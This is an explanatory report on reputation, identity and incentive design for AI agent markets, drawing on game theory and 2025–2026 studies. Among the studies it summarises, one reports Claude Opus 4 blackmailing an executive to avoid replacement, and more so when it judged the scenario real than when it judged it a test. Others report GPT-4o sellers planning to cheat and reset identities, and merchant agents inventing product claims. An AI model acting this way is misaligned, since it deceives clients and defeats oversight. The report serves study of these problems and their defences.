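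De Melo and colleagues warn that someone who knows which model runs an agent could plan around its behaviour in the last round. For example, a partner who expects GPT-5.2 to defect might defect first, while one who faces Claude Sonnet 4.6 can defect in the last round and still expect it to cooperate.

A public record could make the last round with one partner less dangerous, because the agent will usually deal with other partners later. The experiment did not test this, since the researchers told the models it was anonymous. For a record to have this effect, the agent would also have to take future partners into account, as the reasoning models in ALIGN seemed to do when they could expect the game to continue.

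### Responding to being recorded

Jung and colleagues also measured image concern, the extra cooperation an agent shows when it expects others to see its choice. In half the trials, they told the model that future opponents would see its choice and that the choice would raise or lower its score by one point. In the other half, they told it that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

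| | Extra cooperation with well-scored partners | Extra cooperation when choices were public |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think | 53 points | 12 points |
| Ordinary models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B | 37 points | 4 points |

In Jung and colleagues' study, the reasoning models cooperated more in public for most partner scores. The ordinary models were less consistent and sometimes cooperated more in private. The study gives these results only as group averages, so one model could account for much of a group's image concern.

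In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against partners with a perfect +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models may exploit very trustworthy partners when doing so doesn't affect their own reputation. This resembles the way some people treated AI agents that always cooperated.

Both groups responded much more to their partner's record than to the recording of their own behaviour. Players who respond this way would give other agents a strong incentive to keep a good record, but would be much less affected by that incentive themselves. However, each game ended after one round, so a good reputation could never earn the models points, and a model that cared only about points had no reason to respond. The extra cooperation may be a habit the models learned from human writing.

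In a separate test, the models played 30 rounds with one partner, and their written reasoning shows why they might undervalue the future. Qwen3-8B assumed that its partner would cooperate with some probability p, whatever it did. Under the game's payoffs, cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always looks better. This calculation ignores how defecting in one round affects the partner's choices in later rounds, so the model acted as if its discount factor d were 0.

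Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, saying that the best choice for a single round might not give the highest total score. With this sentence, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 80 percentage points higher with generous partners than with extortionate ones, up from 53. The added sentence had no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

Jung and colleagues found that adding a sentence as a reminder made one model respond better to a partner it meets repeatedly. They conclude that a reminder about future reputation can revive cooperation, but the sentence did not mention reputation. It might make an agent give more weight to its record, but they did not use it in the tests with public scores. All five models they tested are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

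### Behaviour on and off the record

A record can mislead if an agent knows which of its deals are recorded. Suppose an agent cooperates in 95% of recorded deals and 60% of the others, and the platform records half of them. Clients see a cooperation rate of 95%, but the agent's rate across all deals is 77.5%.

Research on safety tests suggests that AI agents may behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to prevent their replacement. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

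The model sorted these runs itself, so something else may have influenced both how it sorted them and how it behaved in them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that a model's awareness of being tested reduces its covert misbehaviour. Neither study involved a public reputation, but a model that can recognise a test may also recognise when a deal is being recorded.

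A platform can get more cooperation from a few unpredictable checks than from many announced ones. Under the incentive inequality with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, recording a random 10% of refusals is enough to make a selfish agent cooperate in every deal, provided that all partners act on the record. But if the platform announces in advance which 90% of deals it will record, the agent loses nothing by cheating in the other 10%.

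### An honest mechanic with a bad incentive

Concern for a public record can also make an agent treat its customers worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with the example of a mechanic. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, but only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic shares her customers' interests, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Future customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

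Suppose that the right repair gains a customer 1 and the wrong one loses him 2. An honest mechanic always chooses the right repair, so each of her customers gains 1. A dishonest mechanic chooses it half of the time, so her customers lose 0.5 on average. Customers will hire a mechanic as long as they think the chance that she is dishonest is at most two thirds.

An honest mechanic's customers think there is a 60% chance she is dishonest, and the next car needs a new engine. If she replaces it, their estimate rises to 75%, because dishonest mechanics replace every engine and honest ones replace only half. Nobody hires her again, so she can't repair her reputation. If she does a useless tune-up instead, she proves she is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one.

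The tune-up harms the present customer, and the honest mechanic shares his loss of 2. But suppose every later customer hires a mechanic who has proved honest, and each hire is worth 1 to her. With d = 0.9, that future is worth 9, so the tune-up gives her 7 in total. The correct repair gives her 1, so she does the tune-up.

Customers can predict this. A mechanic who does a tune-up on every car is right only half the time, just like one who replaces every engine. Customers who think there is more than a 50% chance that she is dishonest therefore no longer hire her.

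The problem then spreads to less suspicious customers. If their estimate is 40%, replacing an engine raises it to 57%, which is now too high for anyone to hire her. She therefore avoids replacing engines for these customers too, and they also stay away. Repeating the argument lowers the highest acceptable estimate from two thirds to a half, a third, a fifth, a ninth and so on. Eventually even a slight suspicion stops customers from hiring an honest mechanic. Without a record, she would have no reason to avoid expensive repairs, and the customers who put the chance at 60% would hire her.

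The more an AI agent values future deals, the stronger its incentive to protect its record. This incentive discourages cheating, but it can also discourage necessary acts that look dishonest. For example, if future clients can see only how often an AI agent that examines software has recommended rewrites, the agent might recommend a small fix even when the client needs an expensive rewrite.

Ely and Välimäki also show that these losses can be avoided when customers have long-term interests too. Unlike someone who needs only one repair, a customer who expects to return has a reason to keep hiring the mechanic while learning whether she is honest. A platform could also record whether repairs were necessary, if anyone can establish this afterwards.

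### Reputation in a market for expert advice

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market with similar hidden information. Four experts and four consumers, all run by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a consumer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the consumer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

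Experts knew what each consumer needed and could cheat in three ways. They could under-treat by giving the cheap treatment for a large problem, over-treat by giving the expensive treatment for a small one, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Consumers learned only their own payoff, so they could tell when an expert hadn't solved their problem, but not when they had paid more than necessary for a successful treatment.

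In markets with reputation, consumers could recognise experts from earlier rounds. Each consumer knew only her own dealings, so reputation relied on private memory rather than a public record. The researchers also gave experts one of four objectives. The table shows the estimated effect of reputation on how often experts intended to cheat, in percentage points.

| Expert's objective | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
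|---|---|---|---|
| None given | −5.7 | no estimate | −2.1 |
| Maximise own payoff | −0.4* | no estimate | −1.8 |
| Be fair to both sides | +1.3* | +21.6 | +0.2* |
| Maximise the total payoff | −7.4 | +11.3 | −11.7 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Experts in the first two rows almost always chose the cheap treatment, so they rarely over-treated. Experts who aimed for fairness or a high total payoff over-treated more when consumers could recognise them. Consumers couldn't detect over-treatment, so experts had no reputational reason to avoid it.

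That does not explain why over-treatment increased. The cheap treatment always solved a small problem, so these experts did not need the expensive one to protect their reputation. Erlei and Meub suggest that fair-minded experts over-treated to make payoffs more equal. But recognition affected them mainly in the early rounds, and the difference shrank by about 2.8 points per round. The effect also reversed in markets where experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, with fair-minded experts over-treating more when there was no reputation.

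Even the small reduction in overcharging is uncertain. The estimates cover what experts intended to do with every consumer, including those who went elsewhere. In Erlei and Meub's comparison of market outcomes, AI experts given no objective overcharged 62% of the time without reputation and 100% of the time with it. In an earlier experiment, human experts overcharged 79% of the time when consumers could not recognise them and 62% of the time when they could.

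The experts' objective had a much larger effect than reputation. Without reputation, experts who had no objective or maximised their own payoff gave the wrong treatment for almost every large problem. Those who aimed for fairness or a high total payoff did so less than 7% of the time. However, the experts who maximised the total payoff charged so little that they lost money, so a company would be unlikely to keep using them.

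The experts' objective also affected whether consumers benefited from reputation. When experts had no objective, reputation raised consumers' total earnings over the game from $103 to $184. When experts maximised their own payoff, it lowered them from $160 to $55, less than the $102 consumers would have earned by staying out of the market.

LLM consumers rarely punished dishonest experts. They chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had failed to treat them properly. In the earlier inequality, p was low even though consumers had the information they needed. A public record would also have shown them other consumers' experiences, but that might not have helped, since they hardly responded to their own.

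### Cheating before ratings appear and after they stop mattering

Ratings give buyers little protection from sellers who are new and have no ratings to lose, or who are about to leave and no longer need them. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied both situations in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers run by GPT-4o. The agents traded for ten rounds, and buyers' ratings became public only after a delay.

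A high-quality product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Honest sellers therefore earned $4 on each high-quality product. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6, and the buyer lost $4.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. All planned to take advantage of the last round, when a bad rating would arrive too late to matter. About 43% planned to cheat early, before buyers had any ratings to read, and 16% planned to use the delay between a sale and its rating. Some (23%) considered earning good ratings on cheap products and then cheating on expensive ones. Many also considered returning under a new identity.

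The sellers' actual behaviour was more honest: they misrepresented about 46 of 357 products, or 13%. Yet cheating was profitable in every round, because buyers had enough money to buy every product and did so regardless of ratings. A seller could earn $54 per round by cheating on every product, compared with $16 by selling only high-quality products honestly.

The simulation shows that GPT-4o sellers can plan to exploit a rating system without being told to, and that they cheat less than a seller who cared only about profit would. It cannot show how well ratings deter cheating, because bad ratings never lost a seller a sale.

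Lei and colleagues then let sellers deposit $8 as a guarantee that a product was high-quality. If it was not, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit. After a successful challenge, a cheating seller lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6.

If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating on a guaranteed product earns 6 − 8p on average. Honest selling earns 4, so it earns more than cheating when buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. This threshold is the same in every round because a cheating seller who is challenged loses the deposit right away. Deposits can therefore deter cheating before a seller has a record and after she has stopped caring about it.

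| Average per market | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Misrepresented products | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Misrepresentation fell from 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides gained. But stakes were voluntary, and buyers still bought products without them. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated on those products and kept the full $6. For stakes to work against such a seller, buyers must refuse expensive products that lack a guarantee. The simulation also established the true quality of every product after purchase, which would be much harder for a translation or medical advice.

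Lei and colleagues also sent sellers messages about higher platform fees, serious debts or a price war. Stakes nearly eliminated cheating when the messages were about fees or debts. When the messages were about a price war, sellers misrepresented about 8 products with stakes and 10 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Penalties when the platform cannot check

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied AI merchants that wrote product descriptions and could invent attractive features, such as falsely calling a product organic. The platform saw only buyers' complaints and never learned which claims were true. When merchants had to compete for sales, they invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model, even though they had been told to be honest.

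Complaints are an imperfect measure of deception, because some deceived buyers stay silent and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If the platform lowers a merchant's reputation for every complaint, honest merchants lose reputation too. Buyers also tend to believe merchants with good reputations, so they are less likely to notice and report those merchants' lies. A fixed penalty per complaint is therefore too weak for these merchants, who reach the most customers.

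To address both problems, Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP. If r is a merchant's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of customers who complain, the penalty is

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ is slightly higher than the complaint rate an honest merchant would expect, so ordinary mistakes go unpunished. The term λr makes the penalty larger for merchants with better reputations.

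In the simulations, the complaint threshold τ was about 0.075 and λ was about 3.6. An honest merchant with complaints from 5% of customers would receive no penalty. One with complaints from 15% would be 7.5 percentage points over the threshold, and would receive a penalty of 0.345c with the best possible reputation or 0.21c with a reputation halfway up the scale.

The platform can estimate τ from the lowest complaint rates on the site, but only if enough merchants are nearly honest. It can't learn from complaints alone how much less often customers report a trusted merchant, so λ depends on an assumption. The threshold also permits a little lying. For example, if 40% of deceived customers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, a merchant can deceive about 7% of customers before the penalty begins.

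CARP can protect buyers through selection even if merchants keep lying, because merchants with many complaints lose reputation and then sales. To improve merchants' behaviour as well, Yang and colleagues added SPARC, a short note that appears in a merchant's instructions only after its reputation falls. In the note, they ask the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider behaviour that may have reduced them.

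Merchants whose reputation stayed high however much they lied kept lying, while those that lost sales and received the note invented far fewer features. Showing a different note at the same times did not have the same effect. Explaining the reputation rule in the original instructions also did not produce the self-correction that appeared in the merchants' reasoning after SPARC.

CARP gave better results than the other penalties for all four models tested, counting both harm to buyers and sales lost by honest merchants. Combined with SPARC, a note in the merchant's own instructions, it closed most of the gap to an ideal platform that knows the truth. But a platform controls only the penalty. Unless the merchant's principal adds the note or the model makes the connection itself, the merchant may keep losing sales without becoming more honest.

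## What happens when an identity can be dropped or copied

A merchant with a falling reputation can close its account and open another instead of becoming more honest or accepting fewer sales. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. It weakens every penalty that works only through the record.

People were inventing and dropping online identities long before there were AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a newspaper report about a woman who made up troubles to win sympathy in an online group for eating disorders. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories. In another case, someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they had premature babies,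 and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

### The price of a new name

Suppose again that b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9 in the donation game, and that every refusal reaches the record. If nobody ever helps a refuser again, she saves 1 and loses 18. But suppose she can buy a new identity for 0.5, and that the group helps newcomers as readily as members in good standing. She saves 1 now and pays 0.5 in the next round, which is worth 0.45 today. She comes out ahead and can do the same in every later round, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody helps.

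The group can restore the incentive by making newcomers help for one round without being helped. A refuser who returns under a new name then also misses a benefit of 3 in the next round, worth 2.7 today. This brings her total loss to about 3.2, so she is better off helping. But the group cannot tell her from an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers also lose 3. The member who withholds help from a newcomer saves 1, which leaves a net loss of 2 each time.

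Members can deter cheating by refusing only some newcomers. They have to refuse 37% when a new identity is free and 20% when it costs 0.5. Above a price of about 1.1, they can treat newcomers like anyone else.

Friedman and Resnick call this treatment of newcomers "paying dues", and they prove that a large community cannot do much better if players can get new names for free. In their model, players meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma and can see everything done under each name. Some players leave after every round, newcomers replace them, and everyone occasionally makes a mistake. If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans have to defect on newcomers about 58% of the time. The community then earns about 95% of what it would earn if everyone cooperated.

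Arrangements that are kinder to newcomers do not last. For example, players could trust all newcomers and agree that everyone will defect forever after a single defection, but cooperation would then end the first time somebody defected by mistake or out of malice. Players could also distrust newcomers only after rounds in which somebody defected. In a large community, newcomers would still be distrusted almost all the time, because somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

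In the proof, one player's defection barely changes the total number of defections in a large community, so the way the community treats the next newcomers can't depend much on what she did. She will therefore behave well only if newcomers generally do worse than veterans. Letting veterans take advantage of newcomers is the least wasteful way to do this, because the veterans keep part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers with small deals wastes more.

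Dues take many forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention online trading of playing cards, where a trader without a reputation has to send a card first and hope the other trader reciprocates.

An entry fee would replace these dues with money. The fee need not be wasted, since the site can pass it on to others, but no single fee suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich members care one hundredth as much about a unit of money as poor members do. With their payoffs and a tenth of the players leaving each round, the fee must be at least 111 to deter a rich member from cheating and paying again. A poor member's whole stay is worth only 10, so she would never join. A company whose AI agent handles thousands of orders and a freelancer with two jobs a month might differ as much in how they value money.

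### When a good name is worth cashing in

In the donation game, a player saves 1 by refusing to give, whatever its reputation, but in a market, a well-regarded agent gets larger orders and more of its clients' money, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice of whether to steal.

An agent's reputation in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much recent evidence supports them. The demand function v(F, M) gives the amount of business clients entrust to the agent, which rises with both parts and is zero if either is zero. In the simulations, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.04 gets the same business, 0.2, as one with 0.2 on both measures.

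In each round, the agent either serves its clients honestly or cashes in. If it serves them honestly, it earns a fee f on each unit of business, minus the cost of doing the work well. If it cashes in, it takes a share θ of the business at once, then pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and a reset cost of 0.05. Suppose that d is 0.9 and that ratings change so slowly that the agent can treat them as fixed. Effort then no longer affects the agent's reputation, so it makes none. Serving honestly forever is worth 0.06v/(1 − d), or 0.6v. Cashing in is worth 0.7v, minus 0.05 for the reset, plus about 0.005 from honest work under the new name. The last two columns of the table add a stake, a deposit equal to 10% of the business the agent handles, which it loses if it cheats. Locking up the deposit costs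 the agent 3% of the deposit per round.

| Business entrusted to the agent (v) | Honest service | Cashing in | Honest service with stake | Cashing in with stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a stake, an agent with little business stays honest because it would lose more by resetting its identity than it could gain by stealing. Once v passes about 0.45, it gains more by stealing and resetting. Clients who choose the agent with the best reputation would then be choosing the one with the strongest incentive to steal from them.

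Greater patience reverses this. At d = 0.95, honest service is worth 1.2v, so each extra unit of business adds more to honest earnings than to the possible theft. In general, if ratings change slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when θ is larger than f/(1 − d), and less tempting when θ is smaller. θ is low for a translation agent paid on delivery, which can steal little, and high for an agent that holds its clients' money, so a good record is weaker protection against the agent holding money.

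The 10% stake keeps the agent honest at every level of business in the table, but it also lowers what honest agents earn in each round by 5%. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never makes honest agents work more carefully and can make them less careful, because they earn less from each order and so have less reason to attract orders with good work. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A platform can also reduce the loss to honest agents by paying interest on the stake.

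If the deposit could earn more than 1 − d per round elsewhere, raising it can make cheating relatively more tempting for the busiest agents. When ratings change slowly, however, this effect is never large enough to make an honest agent cheat. These formulas become less accurate as ratings change faster.

A cheat may also prefer to keep its old name. If a site computes a plain average, an agent with 199 good deals and one theft still scores 99.5%. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that keeps its damaged name with one that has to start again under a new one. An agent with an established reputation generally has more reason to cheat if it can keep the name, because much of that reputation survives. The two cases are separate in the model, but a real agent can often choose whichever leaves it better off. Making new names hard to get is therefore not enough if a theft hardly lowers the old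 score.

### Many accounts on one model

A person who opens several accounts has to do the work of all of them, while a company can run copies of one AI agent under a hundred names with little extra effort. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four things an agent's identity can refer to: the trained model; the agent a company sets up by adding instructions, tools and passwords; a single running copy of that agent; or the authority that a person or firm has delegated to it. A reputation record could be attached to any of the four.

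If every copy of an agent has its own record, a company can profit by keeping only the copies that were lucky. Suppose its model does good work in 80% of jobs, and the company opens 100 accounts that each complete ten jobs. About 11 of them will have perfect records by chance. If the company closes the other 89, new clients will see only agents that have never failed. Every record is accurate, but a record that combined all 100 accounts would show a success rate of about 80%.

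How well one copy's record predicts another's behaviour depends on what they share. If two copies have the same model, instructions, tools and principal, a job done by one is almost as good evidence about the other as a job the other did itself. If they share only the model, the strength of the evidence depends on why the first copy succeeded or failed. If an agent misreads dates, the problem probably comes from its model, so other companies' agents that use the same model are likely to misread dates too. But if an agent lies because its principal told it to maximise sales, that is weak evidence about anyone else's agent.

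### Updates under an unchanged name

The opposite problem arises when an agent changes but keeps its name. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a lasting combination of identity, memory and executable code whose model and server can be replaced. This suits an owner who wants to move an unfinished task to another server, but a client who wants to predict the quality of the next job needs to know whether the new model behaves like the old one.

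*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in 5,760 runs with three open-weight models. Each agent received the same character description, the same rules and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The researchers asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a case from one of 12 regulated fields and pushed back against its decision. Another model judged the answers.

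Changing the model sometimes significantly altered how often the agent complied with the rules and sometimes made no measurable difference. Every model claimed it would comply fully, so asking the agent would not have revealed the change. The shared character and memories greatly improved one model's compliance and had a negligible effect on the other two.

The three models came from different developers, so a smaller update might change less. But Kang and colleagues cite Chen and others, who found substantial differences between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment also measured obedience to rules rather than cooperation with a partner, although an agent that breaks a rule under pressure might also break a promise to a client.

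A client can allow for an update by giving less weight to what the agent did before it. If she counts each act under the old model as only a fraction w of an act, the earlier formula for her estimate becomes

(k × m + w × g) / (k + w × n),

where g of the n old acts were good, m is her expectation of AI agents in general and k is the weight she gives it. With k = 10, m = 80% and 90 good acts out of 90, she expects good behaviour 98% of the time if the update changed nothing (w = 1). If she gives the old acts a tenth of their weight, her estimate is 89%. If she ignores them, it falls to 80%, the same as for a newcomer.

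The right weight for an agent's earlier record differs with each update, so it has to be measured each time. Kang and colleagues suggest running the old model twice to see how much its behaviour normally varies, then checking whether the new model differs by more than that. A platform could count the earlier record in full when the difference is within the normal range and give it less weight otherwise.

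A principal has little reason to report an update that makes the agent worse. Replacing a good model with a cheaper one lets the principal profit gradually from the agent's reputation, because clients keep paying for the old quality until enough complaints are recorded. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a more hostile version, in which someone builds a high reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. Many established reputation methods offer no protection against this. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that they assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with a change of code.

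An update does not change who profits from the agent, so even when the old record has become poor evidence about the agent's work, it can still be good evidence about its principal. Discounting old complaints after every update would also let principals escape them just by changing the model whenever the record got bad.

### Selling a good name

An account with a good record is valuable, so its owner may want to sell it. Friedman and Resnick mention two models by Tadelis that show why such sales are not always harmful. In one, skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, which makes names a weaker but still informative signal of skill. In the other, the chance to sell a name gives owners a reason to behave well until they leave, which addresses the last-round problem.

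The buyer of an AI agent can get its model, instructions and memory along with its name, and may then deliver exactly the same work. Someone who bought a human translator's account could not do this. After such a sale, the agent's record is still evidence of its skill, but weaker evidence of its honesty, because the buyer now decides how to use the agent.

In Gatta's model, if v is 1, a thief who never intends to return can take 0.7 from the clients and would pay up to that much for the account. An honest buyer would pay up to 0.6 if d is 0.9, so the thief outbids him. If d is 0.95, the honest buyer would pay up to 1.2 and outbids the thief. The accounts most likely to end up with thieves are therefore those that handle a lot of money for a small fee. If the site shows that an account has changed hands, clients can withhold large sums until the new owner has a record.

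### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in what they make costly. Some make it harder to get a new identity, while others make it less useful.

| Remedy | What it requires | Who bears the burden | How a cheat might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding each agent to a person or firm | Checks on who runs the agent | People without accepted documents, small operators, anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous | Shell companies and hired front men |
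| One credential per person or firm | An issuer that recognises repeat applicants | People who lose their credential or get an undeserved bad record | Borrowed or bought credentials |
| Entry fee | A way to collect payment | Poor and occasional participants | Paying again, if cheating earns more than the fee |
| Stake | Money to lock up and someone to judge misconduct | Honest agents with little capital | Stealing more than the deposit |
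| Ledger of tenure and resets | Reliable reports of every change | Newcomers and principals who update often | Hiding a change |

A company can still open a hundred accounts if each agent is bound to its principal, but clients can see that the accounts belong together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a visible link between each agent and a human principal, so that other agents can see when several agents share a principal. It combines this with a limit of one basic credential per person. If the link is reliable, a principal who cheats through one agent loses business for all the others, which is a stronger deterrent than losing one account. An honest principal with a good record also doesn't have to build trust from scratch for each new agent.

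Tying an agent to a principal does less to deter cheating when the principal can easily replace its own identity. If setting up a company costs less than the company can steal, its owners can profit by cheating under its name and then starting another. Naming a principal also doesn't make it liable, and Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Without such a framework, the prospect of losing future business can still deter a principal, but only one that wants to stay in the market.

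Some systems check that every account belongs to a different human, for example by using biometric data. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that this fails for AI agents because they have no body and anyone can copy them with almost no effort. Limits therefore have to apply to each principal, meaning the person or organization an agent acts for, rather than to each agent.

Friedman and Resnick designed such a limit for people who want to stay anonymous. An applicant chooses a new pseudonym, encrypts it and signs the request with her real identity. The issuer checks that she has not applied before and signs the encrypted pseudonym without being able to read it. She then removes the encryption and has a certified pseudonym that the issuer cannot link to her. Participation is voluntary, but members distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest people have good reason to get one.

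In Friedman and Resnick's model, preventing people from changing names restores almost full cooperation without any mistreatment of newcomers. But nobody can then start over under a new name, even after being judged wrongly. Friedman and Resnick therefore suggest one pseudonym per area of activity, so that a bad record on one kind of site does not follow a person everywhere, though it matters more when the area is wider.

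Stakes work even if nobody knows who the principal is, which makes them attractive for anonymous markets. They also deter cheating in a seller's first and last rounds, as the guarantees in Lei's simulated market did. However, Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit requires some central authority to decide when a participant has misbehaved, while an entry fee does not. It is easy to verify that an agent ran off with a payment, but much harder to establish that a translation was careless.

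A ledger of tenure and resets would show when an account opened and when its model, instructions or owner changed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) includes an identity and tenure ledger in its design for long-lived personal agents. In Su's model, continuity of identity serves as the discount factor d. If the principal replaces the agent, d is zero, and the agent has no future to protect. The model covers one agent working for one principal, so it doesn't show how clients in a market would use such a ledger.

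To make the ledger's entries reliable, Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to a code computed from its model, which changes whenever the model does. They add the agent's cryptographic keys and a link to a responsible human. They also measure the agent's behaviour, because the code can show that the model has changed but not whether the change matters. A company that rents its model from a developer may be unable to supply the code.

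A ledger alone does not prevent whitewashing. It lets clients see that an account is new, but they still have the same reason to distrust every new account. A ledger may also discourage useful updates if clients discount an agent's record whenever its principal fixes a fault. Ledgers are better suited to changes behind an existing name, where binding the agent to its principal does not help.

For AI agents, these two remedies complement each other. A record attached to the principal gives whoever can change the agent's behaviour a reason to keep it trustworthy, and a record of versions helps clients predict what the current version will do. Stakes can protect clients in deals where an agent could steal more than its principal's reputation is worth.

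### Adoption by 2026

In a survey published in April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as independent holders of an identity. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use credentials made for humans. A partner that sees only a shared key cannot tell which agent did a bad job, so the agents using that key cannot have individual histories. These figures describe how organisations manage their own systems, and public marketplaces may differ.

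Otsuka and colleagues also assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines. They rated only one as ready for use, a method called WIMSE/SPIFFE that gives each running program a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves which program is communicating but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting software access to an account, can show that a person authorised an agent, but it does not cover chains in which that agent passes the task on to further agents. A principal may therefore be hard to trace when several agents share a job.

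Public registries have done more to name agents than to make anyone accountable for them. ERC-8004, an August 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting public identifier to which clients can attach feedback. Gatta and colleagues point out that this identifier does not have to be linked to a verified person or firm, so its owner can abandon it and register another.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains and found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, so the number of registrations greatly overstates how many agents use the system. The study recommends that registries hide inactive identities and attach no reputation to them. It also found that many parties had used multiple identities to manipulate ratings, and it proposes limiting the influence of each principal instead of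 each address. It suggests checking for a shared source of funds or verified identity to work out which addresses belong to the same principal.

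## How feedback is faked and what the defences cost

A party with many identities can keep one with a bad record and use the others to praise it or to complain about its rivals. Both tactics weaken the incentive to cooperate. If an agent can repair its record with fake praise, then when it cheats it loses either business or the cost of the repair, whichever is lower. Fake complaints can take away an honest agent's good standing.

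In the ALIGN experiments, two agents that praised each other did little damage because honest agents checked public messages against their own experience. A client choosing among strangers has no experience with them and so cannot make that check.

### One rating in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Suppose a client pays an AI agent for a translation and rates the work 92 from her address, a type of pseudonymous account that anyone can create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that the ERC-8004 registry rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rater needs no deposit and no earlier dealings with the agent, so an owner can send a little money to a new address and praise his own agent from there.

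The registry stores the two parties, the number 92 and up to two tags, words the client chooses to describe what the number measures. A rating can be negative, and its size can reach 10³⁸. The client can link to a file with proof of payment, but nobody has to check it. If she revokes the rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but keeps it.

The registry has no official score. Any person or program can request an average and choose which raters and tags to include. The specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings, because Sybil identities can distort the result. It leaves it to other services to work out which raters are credible, but in May 2026 those services did not yet exist.

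An average can also mix different scales. If one client gives 5 out of 5, another gives 96 out of 100 and a third enters 1 for "yes, it works", the average is 34. Averaging only ratings with the same tag does not solve this. Of 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4, but at least a quarter were 86 or higher.

With almost no limit on the numbers, one rating can move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

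(n + 1) × τ − n × m

changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Restricting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average by submitting perfect ratings. If the agent has n ratings averaging m, raising the average to τ takes n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two perfect ratings to reach 90. On each of the three blockchains in the study, the median agent needed only one.

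### What the registries contained by May 2026

The study covers all registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. To find Sybil reviewers, the researchers traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's address. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source, even across blockchains. They then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers' ratings.

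| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Registrations with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
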